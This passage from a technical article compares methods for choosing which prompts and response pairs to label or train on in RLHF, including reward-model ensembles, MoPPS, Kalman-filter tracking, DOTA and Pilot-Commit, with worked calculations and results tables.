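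| Saved responses from an earlier policy | Scoring | The policy has changed since |
| New responses from a smaller model | Some generation, plus scoring | The smaller model fails on different prompts |
| Predictors that read only the prompt | Almost nothing after training | Pulls unusual prompts towards the average |

A reward model with 8 billion parameters needs about 48 trillion operations to score five 500-token responses to a 100-token prompt, slightly more than a policy of the same size needs to write them. Scoring runs faster per operation because the model can process all the tokens at once, but four separate reward models would still take about 190 trillion operations. Having a 1-billion-parameter model write the responses would save only 35 trillion of the 230 trillion operations needed for writing and scoring together. It therefore makes more sense to build the ensemble as one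 large shared network with many small output networks, or *heads*, because the large network runs only once per response.

Stored responses are the easiest to get, but they often come from many different models. For example, Melikidze and colleagues collected responses from 30 open models in 12 families. If a weak model and a strong one answer the same prompt, the gap between their responses may be much wider than any gap between two responses from the policy. Stored responses may be more useful for finding topics on which the reward models disagree, since some of that disagreement probably concerns the topic itself. Responses from an earlier version of the policy are a better match for its current responses, as long as the policy hasn't changed much.

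For a prompt-only predictor, the developer runs the ensemble once on a training sample of prompts and responses, then fits two regressions. One predicts the ensemble's mean gap for a fixed pair of responses, and the other predicts the standard deviation of that gap across the reward models. This is better than fitting a separate regression for each reward model, much as Hasanaliyev and colleagues fitted one for each policy, if each regression forecasts its own model's highest score minus its lowest. All four regressions may then forecast a gap of 3 for a prompt on which the models prefer opposite responses.

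A developer could also fit the same regression to several random subsets of the training prompts and measure how much the forecasts differ. This spread measures uncertainty about the regression, which more training prompts would reduce. It doesn't measure disagreement between the reward models, so the forecasts for a prompt can match closely even when the reward models give it different gaps.

### Which comparisons to label automatically

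If the ensemble labels the pairs itself, it should label those with a large lower bound on the reward gap. It would give the agreed and disputed pairs above the same label, but a rater would have a 12% chance of disagreeing with it on the agreed pair and a 31% chance on the disputed pair, so the disputed pair seems a better candidate for a human label.

Melikidze and colleagues tested both signals on UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, an ensemble of small heads on a shared network scored the 30 responses, and a selection rule picked two of them. A large language model then judged which was better. They used the resulting pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows how much each improved over its starting point on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

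| Pair chosen for each prompt | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Large gap, with some randomness | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest gap on an optimistic estimate | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues count differences of at least 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model as significant. By that standard, choosing uncertain pairs produced a worse DPO policy than choosing pairs at random, and a reward model that was no better. Choosing pairs with large gaps worked better for both. These experiments chose pairs within a prompt, from responses that differed more than samples from a single policy would, so the results may not carry over to choosing prompts.

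The optimistic rule did well even though it favours disputed pairs. Adding one standard deviation gives the disputed pair above a gap of 4.55 and the agreed pair only 2.14. A judge labelled every pair in this experiment, so an overestimated gap didn't by itself produce a wrong label. When the ensemble provides the labels, it can, so a developer in that position should use the lower bound.

The case for labelling the comparisons with the most ensemble disagreement is therefore weaker than it first seems. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons this way did no better than random selection for training reward models. Xu, Lu and colleagues report more favourable evidence: sending a reward model's most uncertain comparisons to a strong language-model judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random ones. But in their method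 the judge's verdict replaces the reward model's, so each call can correct a mistake directly, whereas a training label has to improve the reward model's verdicts on other comparisons.

How one measures disagreement also matters. Zhao and Jun argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) that a comparison deserves a label when the plausible range for its gap includes zero, however narrow that range is. Suppose the four models gave gaps of 9, 3, 8 and 4. The standard deviation is again 2.55, but the lower bound is 3.45 and every model prefers A, so a label would probably add little. Zhao and Jun report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference datasets. They aim to get the direction of every comparison right, including near-ties, which matter less if one only wants a better policy.

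People may also disagree among themselves. Xu, Lu and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that more training data would reduce from uncertainty caused by differences in human preference, and send comparisons to the judge only for the first kind. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains eight reward models so that together they match the share of annotators who chose each response. An even split in such an ensemble may reflect a real difference in taste, which a single human label won't settle.

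### An experiment with 100 reward heads

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest published result for using disagreement to choose what to label. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The reward model had a main head for its best estimate and 100 extra heads, called particles. Each particle sums the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. Together, the particles add less than 5% to the parameter count.

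Each round of labelling goes like this:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs of responses to a prompt, every particle gives the probability that a rater prefers the first.
3. The pair whose probabilities vary most across the particles goes to the rater.
4. The reward model learns from the 64 new labels, and the policy takes a training step.

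The variance in step 3 is calculated across reward heads for one pair, while preference variance (PVar) is calculated across pairs for one reward model. The step 3 variance would be 0.098 for the disputed pair with gaps of 5, −1, 4 and 0. It would be only 0.0004 for the pair with gaps of 9, 3, 8 and 4, because all four gaps imply a probability above 95% that the same response is better. The rule therefore mostly ignores disagreement about the size of a gap when the heads all strongly favor the same response.

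In one example, the task was to classify a comment about getting water from food as positive or negative. The most informative pair of responses was "positive" and "Neutral", while the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Labeling the second pair would teach the reward model almost nothing about the task.

Asghari and colleagues use disagreement to choose what the rater sees, but they added this rule to a basic online algorithm that also uses wide gaps. Much of the policy's training uses pairs that match the response with the highest estimated reward against the one with the lowest, and these pairs need no new labels.

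With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy did as well against the original model as one trained by ordinary offline RLHF on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data. Disagreement explains only part of the tenfold saving, because an online version that labelled random pairs also did much better than the offline method, which collected all its labels before updating the policy.

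A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than human annotators, provided the ratings during training and decided the final comparisons. Human annotators are less consistent and may penalize habits that the reward model scores highly.

The method reduces labeling much more than generation. It generates 32 responses per label, including those for a second batch of prompts that it uses only to update the policy, while the offline method needs about four. At those rates, 20,000 labels take about 640,000 responses, compared with 800,000 for the offline method's 200,000 labels. Asghari and colleagues label one pair for every prompt and leave the selection of prompts to future work. A developer could extend the rule by ranking prompts by how much the ensemble disagrees on their most disputed pair, but would first have to generate the responses or predict the disagreement from the prompt.

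### Mistakes that all the models share

An ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all of its members make. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) showed this early on with ensembles of five reward models, each with at most 3 billion parameters. Some ensembles combined models from separate pretraining runs, while others combined models that shared one pretrained network and differed only in the random seed for reward training. The separately pretrained ensembles were more diverse and worked better. When the largest reward models picked the best of several summaries, the chosen summaries beat the original policy's 90% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model.

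In both kinds of ensemble, the reward models still shared some errors. When a policy was trained for helpfulness against an ensemble of separately pretrained models, about half of its responses were lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. A policy trained to summarize wrote summaries twice as long as before. If every reward model overrates lists, then a prompt that sometimes elicits a list will have a wide gap with a high lower bound, and the models will agree closely on it.

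Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal errors shared by every model in the ensemble. If a response were one point worse and every model overrated it by one more point, the scores and the disagreement between models would stay the same. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as human labels or an automatic correctness check.

With that kind of evidence, one can estimate how many independent models an ensemble is worth. If $K$ models have equally variable errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is the same as for

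$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four of their models were worth about 1.5. They measured the errors against another learned judge, however, and that judge's own mistakes look like errors shared by all four, so the true number may be higher.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found similar overlap in the errors of language-model judges. Ten open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding a second copy of a judge trained with a different random seed increased the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11. A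 hundred heads on one shared network are therefore probably equivalent to far fewer than a hundred independent reward models, although the paper's results are for judges, not models that output a continuous score.

Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by combining strong and weak judges. But the combined panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so a more diverse panel can be less accurate.

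Penalizing disagreement doesn't seem to help much when a developer uses an ensemble to choose the best response. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the plain average usually did about as well as the average minus one standard deviation. Afrin and Shihab found no clear difference when five models chose among 32 solutions to each math problem. They used only 120 test problems, though, so they could have missed a modest difference. The lower bound may be more useful for deciding which pairs to label automatically, because the developer can leave out doubtful pairs instead of having to pick a response for every prompt.

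A developer who relies on the lower bound should also allow for error that the reward models share. If comparisons with human labels suggest that this error has a standard deviation of 1 point in the gap, the bound for the agreed pair falls from 1.86 to about 1. Estimating this error requires human labels on some randomly chosen pairs on which the models agree, because people who label only disputed pairs will never see the lists that every reward model overrates.

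## Predicting from earlier statistics and similar prompts

A developer who has already trained on a prompt has scores for its earlier responses, and using them to predict the prompt's reward gap takes almost no compute. The main weakness of these scores is that they become outdated, because the policy changes with every update. Many prompts have no scores yet. For those, the developer can use statistics from another model or from similar prompts.

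### Keeping a record for each prompt

*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* describes Model Predictive Prompt Selection (MoPPS). For verifiable rewards, MoPPS stores two numbers per prompt, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which act as running counts of successes and failures. Together they define a Beta distribution, which shows how plausible each success rate between 0 and 1 is. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and it narrows as the counts grow. Both numbers start at 1, which makes all success rates equally plausible.

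When the policy writes $k$ responses to the prompt and $s$ of them are correct, MoPPS updates the counts:

$$\alpha' = \lambda\alpha + (1-\lambda)\alpha_0 + s, \qquad \beta' = \lambda\beta + (1-\lambda)\beta_0 + (k - s)$$

Here $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ are the starting values, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the old counts keep. They keep their full weight when $\lambda = 1$, and a smaller $\lambda$ discounts old results, which came from an older policy.

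Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the policy succeeds on 2 of 8 attempts at a new problem. Then $\alpha$ becomes 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 3 and $\beta$ becomes 0.5 + 0.5 + 6 = 7, for an estimated success rate of 30%. On the next visit, the policy succeeds on 5 of 8 attempts. Both $\alpha$ (1.5 + 0.5 + 5) and $\beta$ (3.5 + 0.5 + 3) become 7, so the estimate rises to 50%. Without discounting, the counts would be 8 and 10 and the estimate 44%, further from the latest result of 62.5%.

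To choose a batch, MoPPS takes a random set of candidates, draws one success rate from each candidate's distribution, and keeps the prompts whose draws are closest to 0.5. This is *Thompson sampling*, a standard way to balance good known options against uncertain ones. If MoPPS used the means instead, it would rank every untried prompt at the top, because their means are exactly 0.5. An untried prompt's draw falls between 0.4 and 0.6 only 20% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompt with counts of 7 and 7, and about 1% for a prompt that the policy failed on all eight times.

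The table compares average accuracy for MoPPS, random selection and DAPO's filter.

| Policy and task | Random | DAPO's filter | MoPPS | Responses saved relative to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, math | 48.57% | 52.00% | 51.83% | 75% |
| 7 billion, math | 59.31% | 62.42% | 62.20% | 75% |
| 3 billion, number puzzles | 69.87% | 74.95% | 74.46% | 78% |
| 7 billion, number puzzles | 77.84% | 81.26% | 82.18% | 76% |
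| 3 billion, geometry | 40.69% | 44.33% | 45.15% | 61% |
| 7 billion, geometry | 46.22% | 48.11% | 48.24% | 58% |

MoPPS generates as many responses as random selection, so it saves responses only compared with the filter. Compared with random selection, it reaches higher accuracy with the same number of responses, or the same accuracy in up to about 1.8 times fewer steps. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates stayed above 0.5 once the records had built up.

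### When the policy moves between visits

In one MoPPS experiment, records collected before training became less useful as training went on. The experiment sampled eight responses to each of the 7,500 training problems before training the smaller math model, and used the results as starting counts. When MoPPS kept updating the counts, the model learned faster at first but finished at 51.67% accuracy, no better than without the extra 60,000 responses. When the counts stayed fixed, selection worked reasonably well early on, but accuracy later deteriorated as the counts became less correlated with the actual success rates.

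The right amount of discounting depends on the task. On the number puzzles, $\lambda = 0.5$ worked better than no discounting or using only the latest visit, while the math runs used no discounting. The paper also proves a bound on the error of the estimated success rate, but the bound is too loose to help choose $\lambda$. With eight responses per visit and $\lambda = 0.5$, applying the bound repeatedly gives a limit above 1 even at 50% confidence, and an error in a success rate can't exceed 1.

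MoPPS discounts a prompt's record only when it selects that prompt again. If the policy failed a problem eight times and has since learned to solve half of such problems, the record still shows eight failures, and the prompt is unlikely to be selected again. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a Kalman filter, which tracks a drifting quantity from noisy measurements. For each prompt, the filter stores an estimate of the log-odds of success and a variance $P$ that measures the estimate's uncertainty.

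After every training step, the method increases $P$ for all prompts, visited or not, by an amount proportional to the size of the change in the policy's parameters. When the policy next attempts the prompt, the estimate moves part of the way towards the new result:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \frac{P}{P+R}\,\big(\text{observed log-odds} - \text{old estimate}\big), \qquad R = \frac{1}{k\,p(1-p)}$$

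$R$ is the noise in the measurement. For eight responses at a success rate near 50%, it is 0.5. If $P$ is also 0.5, because the policy has changed a lot since the last visit, the estimate moves halfway to the new measurement. If $P$ is 0.1, it moves one-sixth of the way. So the filter discounts old measurements quickly when the policy is changing quickly, which a fixed $\lambda$ can't do.

The method then ranks prompts by the expected value of $p(1-p)$, given the uncertainty in $p$. Uncertainty raises this score for prompts with extreme success rates but lowers it for those near 50%, where $p(1-p)$ is already at its maximum, contrary to Zhu and colleagues' claim that it always raises the score. With a variance of 4 in the log-odds, the score of a prompt with an estimated success rate of 5% rises from about 0.05 to 0.08, while that of a prompt at 50% falls from 0.25 to 0.15. This is still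 sensible, because it gives neglected prompts another chance of being selected and lowers the rank of prompts that only look ideal.

On math problems with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, the filter's predicted success rates were off by about 0.15 on average, compared with 0.40 for MoPPS. Part of that difference arises because MoPPS deliberately adds noise by predicting with random draws. With the same number of responses, the filter averaged 31.7% on six math benchmarks and MoPPS 30.0%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, they averaged 51.7% and 50.1%. The difference was much larger with a 7-billion-parameter model, 55.6% against 48.2%, but Zhu and colleagues report that the other methods' accuracy degraded during training, so stability may matter more than forecasting in that case. When they replaced the policy-dependent increase in $P$ with a constant one, accuracy in a test on the smallest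 model fell from 73.8% to 72.6%.

### An adaptation for reward-model scores

Both methods track a success rate, which reward-model scores don't provide. The MoPPS paper suggests using a threshold to turn richer rewards into successes and failures, but this discards the size of the gap. If half of a prompt's responses score just above the threshold and half just below, the prompt appears to have an ideal 50% success rate, although its responses score almost the same.

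A developer could instead track the mean and the variance of the scores. The version below is an adaptation of MoPPS, with no published experiments behind it. For each prompt, it stores an estimated mean $m$ and variance $v$, along with two numbers, $n$ and $\nu$, for how much evidence each estimate rests on. After a visit with $k$ scores that average $\bar r$, the updates are

$$n' = \lambda n + (1-\lambda) n_0 + k, \qquad m' = \frac{\lambda n m + (1-\lambda) n_0 m_0 + k \bar r}{n'}$$

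$$\nu' = \lambda \nu + (1-\lambda)\nu_0 + (k-1), \qquad v' = \frac{\lambda \nu v + (1-\lambda)\nu_0 v_0 + \sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}{\nu'}$$

The starting values $m_0$ and $v_0$ are averages over the whole prompt pool, and $n_0$ and $\nu_0$ are their weights.

The hacking request's scores were 3.1, 2.8, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.9, and their squared deviations from the prompt's mean add up to 13.05. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the pool's average mean and variance are both 1, and both starting weights are 4, the estimated variance becomes (2 + 2 + 13.05) / 8 = 2.13. By the next visit the policy has learned to refuse, and the scores are 3.0, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1 and 2.8, with squared deviations that add up to 0.10. The estimated variance falls to 1.06 and the estimated mean rises from 1.02 to 1.88. Together, these changes suggest that the policy has learned to handle the request, whereas a falling variance with a low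 mean would suggest that it now fails every time.

The squared deviations have to be calculated within each visit. Pooling all ten scores would give a variance of 2.53, higher than before, because the improvement between visits would count as spread. The record lags because it includes earlier visits, so it is still at 1.06 even though the latest five scores have a variance of only 0.025. A developer could reduce this lag by tracking the logarithm of the variance with a Kalman filter, as Zhu and colleagues do for log-odds.

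Thompson sampling multiplies $v$ by $\nu$, divides by a random draw from a chi-squared distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, and trains on the prompts with the largest results. After one visit, 90% of these results fall between about half and three times the estimate. The method assumes roughly normal scores. If a policy gives a bad response one time in 20, two visits with five responses each will include no bad responses 60% of the time, and the recorded scores will then show almost no spread.

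Records like these help only if the run returns to the same prompts. In the MoPPS experiments, the smaller math run had enough responses to visit each problem about 12 times on average, and the puzzle runs had enough for about 15. Preference training often uses a much larger pool of prompts and makes fewer passes over it. Three rounds of online DPO on 30% of the pool average less than one visit per prompt, so most predictions would come from the starting values.

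### Borrowing another model's record

Better starting values could come from a different model that has already answered the prompts. *ThinkPrior* (2026) does this for verifiable rewards. It converts the other model's success rates into Beta distributions with limited weight, so that the policy's own results can soon override them. Early in training, this more than halved the number of prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong. With DAPO, the policy generated 10.6% fewer responses for the same number of updates and the same average accuracy on a math benchmark. That figure doesn't count the other model's responses, but these are generated only once, and several training runs can reuse the records.

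The evidence on preference data is for mean reward. Xiao and colleagues ranked prompts by difficulty for two policies, and the two rankings had a rank correlation of about 0.68. More than 9,000 prompts were in the hardest quarter for both policies, which is about 60% of the quarter, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to reuse mean rewards, but it doesn't establish that reward gaps transfer.

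The correlation could come from the reward model's per-prompt offset, which shifts both policies' scores equally. In the extreme case, the offset could account for 68% of the variation in mean reward, with the rest unrelated between the policies, and the correlation would still be about 0.68. The agreement with GPT-4o's difficulty ratings makes this extreme case unlikely. But any part of the correlation that comes from the offset doesn't help predict gaps, because the offset cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's.

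Even a truly difficult prompt may not produce widely spread rewards. One policy may always refuse the hacking request, while another refuses four times out of five and complies otherwise. Both policies' mean rewards could rank high in the pool, but the first would have almost no reward gap and the second a large one. The two policies that Xiao and colleagues compared also appear, from their names, to belong to the Llama 3.1 family. Policies from different families might agree less.

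A direct test would sample responses to a few hundred prompts from both policies and correlate the reward variances. It needs many responses per prompt. Under the earlier assumptions about noisy targets, two sets of five responses per prompt from the *same* policy would give variances with a correlation of only about 0.29. A developer who finds a correlation of 0.25 using five responses per prompt might conclude that variance doesn't transfer, when it transfers almost perfectly.

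### Sharing statistics between similar prompts

When a prompt has no record from any model, its neighbours may have one. Similarity of wording is a weak guide for math, as the correlation of 0.2 that Qu and colleagues found shows. Zhang and colleagues try to improve on it by teaching the similarity measure what the policy's responses look like. Their method, DOTA, is the cluster-based one from the earlier comparison of compute costs. One round of it works like this:

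1. Draw 3% of the questions at random. The policy writes two responses to each, and a reward model decides which is chosen and which rejected.
2. Use these examples to fine-tune a small embedding model, so that a question's embedding resembles that of its own question-and-responses text more than those of other questions.
3. Embed every question in the pool with the tuned model and group them into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts each point with its nearest cluster centre.
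4. Pick the cluster with the highest sampling score, draw some questions from it, generate and label a pair of responses for each, and update the cluster's score. Repeat until the pairs cover 30% of the pool.
5. Train the policy on those pairs with DPO, then make the updated policy the new reference model.

Steps 1 to 3 happen once, and steps 4 and 5 repeat for three iterations. The fine-tuning in step 2 is *contrastive*. For question $x_i$ and its full example $d_i = (x_i, y_i^+, y_i^-)$, where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one, the loss is

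$$-\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(x_i, d_i)}}{e^{\text{sim}(x_i, d_i)} + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{\text{sim}(x_i, d_j)}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. Two questions with similar wording can need quite different answers, and this loss should move them apart. It contains no scores or probabilities, however. It can group questions whose responses are about similar things, but nothing in it makes the reward gaps within a cluster similar.

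The sampling score in step 4 is an *upper confidence bound*, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to the cluster's average so far:

$$\text{score}_j = \overline{\text{PFP}}_j + a\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln \sum_k T_k}{T_j + 1}}, \qquad a = \frac{\text{number of clusters}}{1 + \sum_k T_k}$$

$T_j$ is the number of times the method has sampled cluster $j$, and PFP is preference perplexity, which DOTA predicts instead of the reward gap. With 125 clusters, the number used for HH-RLHF, the bonus for a cluster sampled once is about 2.2 after 125 draws and 0.3 after 1,000. The method therefore explores early on and later favours clusters with a high average. Results were stable with 50 to 250 clusters and worse with 5 or 2,000.

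### What preference perplexity measures

Preference perplexity is the policy's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the chosen one:

$$\text{PFP} = \log \pi(y^- \mid x) - \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$$

PFP is positive when the policy was more likely to write the response that the reward model scored lower. The reward model affects only the sign, so PFP would be the same if the two responses scored 3.0 and 2.9 instead of 3.0 and −3.0. PFP needs no separate calculation, because the policy computes the probabilities of the responses while writing them.

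Zhang and colleagues derive PFP by splitting the DPO gradient into a weight and a direction. They refresh the reference model whenever the policy drifts too far from it. With their settings, this keeps the implicit reward gap below about 0.32, so the weight stays between 0.42 and 0.58 and one can treat it as a constant 1/2. This part of the argument is sound. The gradient of the loss is then approximately $\beta/2$ times the gradient of PFP.

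The paper then concludes that pairs with a larger PFP are "mathematically guaranteed to provide the strongest learning signals". This doesn't follow, because the size of a quantity doesn't determine the size of its gradient. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on a pair changes its PFP from 50 to −50, but reverses the gradient without changing its length. The earlier one-parameter policy, which refuses with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, is another counterexample. If refusal is the chosen response, PFP is $-\theta$. It is −4.6 when the policy refuses 99% of the time and 4.6 when it refuses 1% of the time, but its slope is −1 in both cases.

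PFP may still be useful for finding pairs on which the policy's preferences conflict with the reward model's, and a developer might reasonably want more of those pairs. But this argument is separate from the one about gradients and needs support from the training results.

Another difficulty is that PFP depends on response length, because it sums over tokens. Each additional token lowers a response's log-probability, so a long response is nearly always less probable than a short one. Suppose the policy assigns two responses the same average log-probability, −0.5 per token. If the chosen response has 600 tokens and the rejected one 400, PFP is 300 − 200 = 100. If the lengths are swapped, PFP is −100. By comparison, changing one response's average by 0.05 per token over 400 tokens changes PFP by only 20.

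DOTA will therefore tend to favour clusters in which the reward model prefers the longer response, and training on them could teach the policy to write longer responses. Zhang and colleagues defend summing over tokens because alignment concerns whole responses and averaging per token would weaken the preference signal. DPO also sums over tokens, but long chosen and long rejected responses both add terms to its gradient, whereas a long rejected response lowers PFP. Repeating the experiments with per-token averages, or with pairs of similar length, would show how much of DOTA's benefit comes from length.

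Length also affects how DOTA explores. The uncertainty bonus is rarely above 2 or 3, while differences in length can shift a cluster's average PFP by tens of units. Unless the implementation rescales PFP, the bonus should have little influence on which cluster DOTA picks next. Yet exploration seemed to matter in practice, since accuracy on the Llama model fell from 42.79% to 40.87% when DOTA always picked the cluster with the highest average.

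### What DOTA gains

The main experiments used HH-RLHF prompts and three policies, with three runs each. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks with objective answers, such as math problems, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions. The last column is for the Llama model.

| Pairs used for training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-1.7B | EFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 39.25% | 49.44% | 42.89% | 5.82 |
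| Ordered by reward gap (Curry) | 39.36% | 49.63% | 43.03% | 10.91 |
| Best 30% by Less-is-More | 41.56% | 51.47% | 44.80% | 11.29 |
| Top 30% by PFP, after generating all | 42.74% | 52.82% | 45.78% | 10.80 |
| DOTA | 42.79% | 52.60% | 45.57% | 5.97 |
| All | 42.43% | 52.90% | 45.79% | 19.80 |

Curry, a baseline from earlier work, presents pairs in order of increasing reward gap. Less-is-More combines the reward gap with the implicit one.

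DOTA beat random selection by about 3 points on every model and used less than 3% more compute on Llama. It did about as well as training on everything, slightly better on Llama and slightly worse on the two Qwen models. It also matched the version that generates every pair and keeps those with the highest PFP, so estimating PFP by cluster seems to reduce performance very little. Objective benchmarks are less affected by a judge's bias toward long answers, so length is less likely to explain the whole gain.

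On four open-ended benchmarks judged by a language model, Llama scored 61.88% when trained on data selected by DOTA, 57.21% on randomly selected data and 61.95% on all the data. Zhang and colleagues caution that a judge with the same biases as the reward model could inflate such scores. With a weaker reward model, DOTA still scored higher than random selection (59.69% versus 56.28%).

For a developer interested in gaps, the most relevant ablation replaces the tuned embeddings with other ways of grouping the questions:

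| Basis for the clusters | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B | EFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned question embeddings | 39.25% | 5.82 |
| Embeddings tuned on paraphrased questions | 39.67% | 5.95 |
| Response length | 40.38% | 7.76 |
| Reward gap | 40.56% | 10.37 |
| Entropy of the responses | 41.19% | 8.16 |
| DOTA's tuned embeddings | 42.79% | 5.97 |

Clustering by reward gap beat random selection by 1.3 points but scored 2.2 points below DOTA, and it took nearly twice as much compute. On the Qwen models, it scored 1.0 and 1.9 points below DOTA. Zhang and colleagues argue that a gap measured by a fixed reward model doesn't reflect what the policy has already learned, so the method keeps selecting pairs from which the policy has little more to learn. That explanation is plausible. However, the experiment didn't test a gap predictor, because it measured every question's gap by generating responses for the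 whole pool. It is also unclear whether the gap was used only to form the clusters or also to choose among them.

The row for untuned embeddings may repeat the random baseline by mistake. Its accuracy matches that of random selection to two decimal places for all three models, and its compute is the same apart from rounding. Two different methods are unlikely to match this closely. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that untuned embeddings do help. On the open-ended benchmarks, DOTA without any warm-up reached 60.38% with Llama, 3.2 points above random selection, and warming up on 3% of the questions added another 1.5 points. The untuned clusters also accounted for about two-thirds of the gain on the larger Qwen model and a quarter on the smaller one. Increasing the warm-up to 25% of the questions added only 0.2 points on Llama.

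A developer could replace PFP in DOTA's procedure with each cluster's average reward gap or variance. This adaptation is also untested, and it can only work if gaps differ more between clusters than within them. If clusters account for a share $\rho$ of the variation in gaps, and everything is roughly normal, choosing the top 30% of clusters raises the average gap by about $1.16\sqrt{\rho}$ standard deviations. The increase is 0.23 standard deviations when $\rho = 0.04$, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.2, and 0.58 when $\rho = 0.25$. The warm-up responses already have reward scores, so a developer can use them to estimate $\rho$ before generating anything else.

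Zhang and colleagues warn that the tuned embeddings may fail on questions very unlike those in the warm-up sample. A 3% sample will often miss rare types. If a pool contains six prompts of some unusual kind, there is an 83% chance that none is in the sample. K-means will still assign each one to a cluster and give it that cluster's average. One safeguard is to measure how far each question lies from the nearest warm-up example and sample the most distant ones directly.

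## Checking a gap predictor and deciding whether it pays

A developer can generate a few responses to a prompt and compare their scores instead of predicting the gap. These pilot samples come from the current policy, need no regression or stored records, and can go into training afterwards. A gap predictor is worth having only if it beats both pilot sampling with the same compute and choosing prompts at random, which takes no compute.

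### Pilot-Commit

The pilot method of Kim and colleagues goes by the name Pilot-Commit. One training step with 64 responses per prompt works like this:

1. Draw 384 prompts. The policy writes 16 responses to each, and an automatic check marks them right or wrong.
2. Keep the prompts with between 2 and 12 correct responses, a success rate of 12.5% to 75%.
3. Add those prompts to a buffer, and discard any that have waited there for more than four steps. Remove prompts with 16 correct responses from the pool for good.
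4. Take 128 prompts from the buffer, write 48 more responses to each, and train on all 64.

The limits in step 2 are asymmetric because, as the policy improves, variance tends to rise on hard prompts and fall on easy ones. To save time, the pilot samples for the next training step are generated alongside the last 48 responses for the current one, so they come from a policy at least one update old.

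The table shows how many responses, in millions, each method generated before it first reached a target accuracy on math benchmarks.

| Policy and responses per prompt | GRPO | DAPO | Pilot-Commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 128 | 15.97 | 42.02 | 10.57 |
| 4 billion, 64 | 2.50 | never | 1.66 |
| 8 billion, 64 | 1.56 | 2.70 | 1.04 |
| 14 billion, 64 | 4.10 | 4.92 | 2.15 |
| 1.5 billion, 16 | 1.97 | 4.49 | 1.93 |
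| 4 billion, 16 | 0.73 | 1.69 | 0.51 |
| 8 billion, 16 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 0.47 |
| 14 billion, 16 | 0.52 | never | 0.51 |

On the largest model with 64 responses per prompt, a Pilot-Commit step took 299 seconds and a GRPO step took 248. The totals in the table correspond to about 175 and 500 steps, so Pilot-Commit needed roughly 14.5 hours and GRPO 34. These ratios are somewhat unreliable because each target is the peak of one method's accuracy curve. Such curves are noisy and usually flatten late in training, so a small difference in accuracy can greatly change how many steps a method needs to reach the target.

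The lower limit on the success rate seems to matter more than the upper one. Removing the lower limit made the smallest model slightly worse, because it spent responses on prompts that were too hard for it, while removing the upper limit left its final accuracy about the same. Eight pilot samples were slightly more efficient than sixteen but removed more prompts too early, because a prompt with a success rate of 80% has a 17% chance of eight correct responses in a row and a 3% chance of sixteen.

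A developer doesn't have to fix the number of pilot samples in advance. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) includes a version that keeps sampling until it has enough signal, for example a set number of correct responses, so hard prompts get more responses than easy ones. This is riskier with reward-model scores, because a rule that stops at the first large gap would often stop because of a single wrong score.

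### How noisy a small pilot is

Kim and colleagues say the most immediate open problem is extending Pilot-Commit to learned reward models. Sixteen samples are plenty for a right-or-wrong check. A prompt the policy solves half the time passes the filter 99% of the time, and one it solves 1% of the time passes about 1% of the time.

The spread of a continuous score is much harder to estimate. If a prompt's scores are normally distributed, the sample variance from $n$ responses has a relative standard error of

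$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}$$

The table shows what this means for a prompt whose true variance is 1. The last column gives the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences between prompts, assuming as before that the standard deviation of true variances across prompts is half their mean.

| Pilot samples | Relative standard error | Range of the middle 90% of estimates | Share that is real |
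|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.004 to 3.8 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.18 to 2.4 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.37 to 1.9 | 47% |
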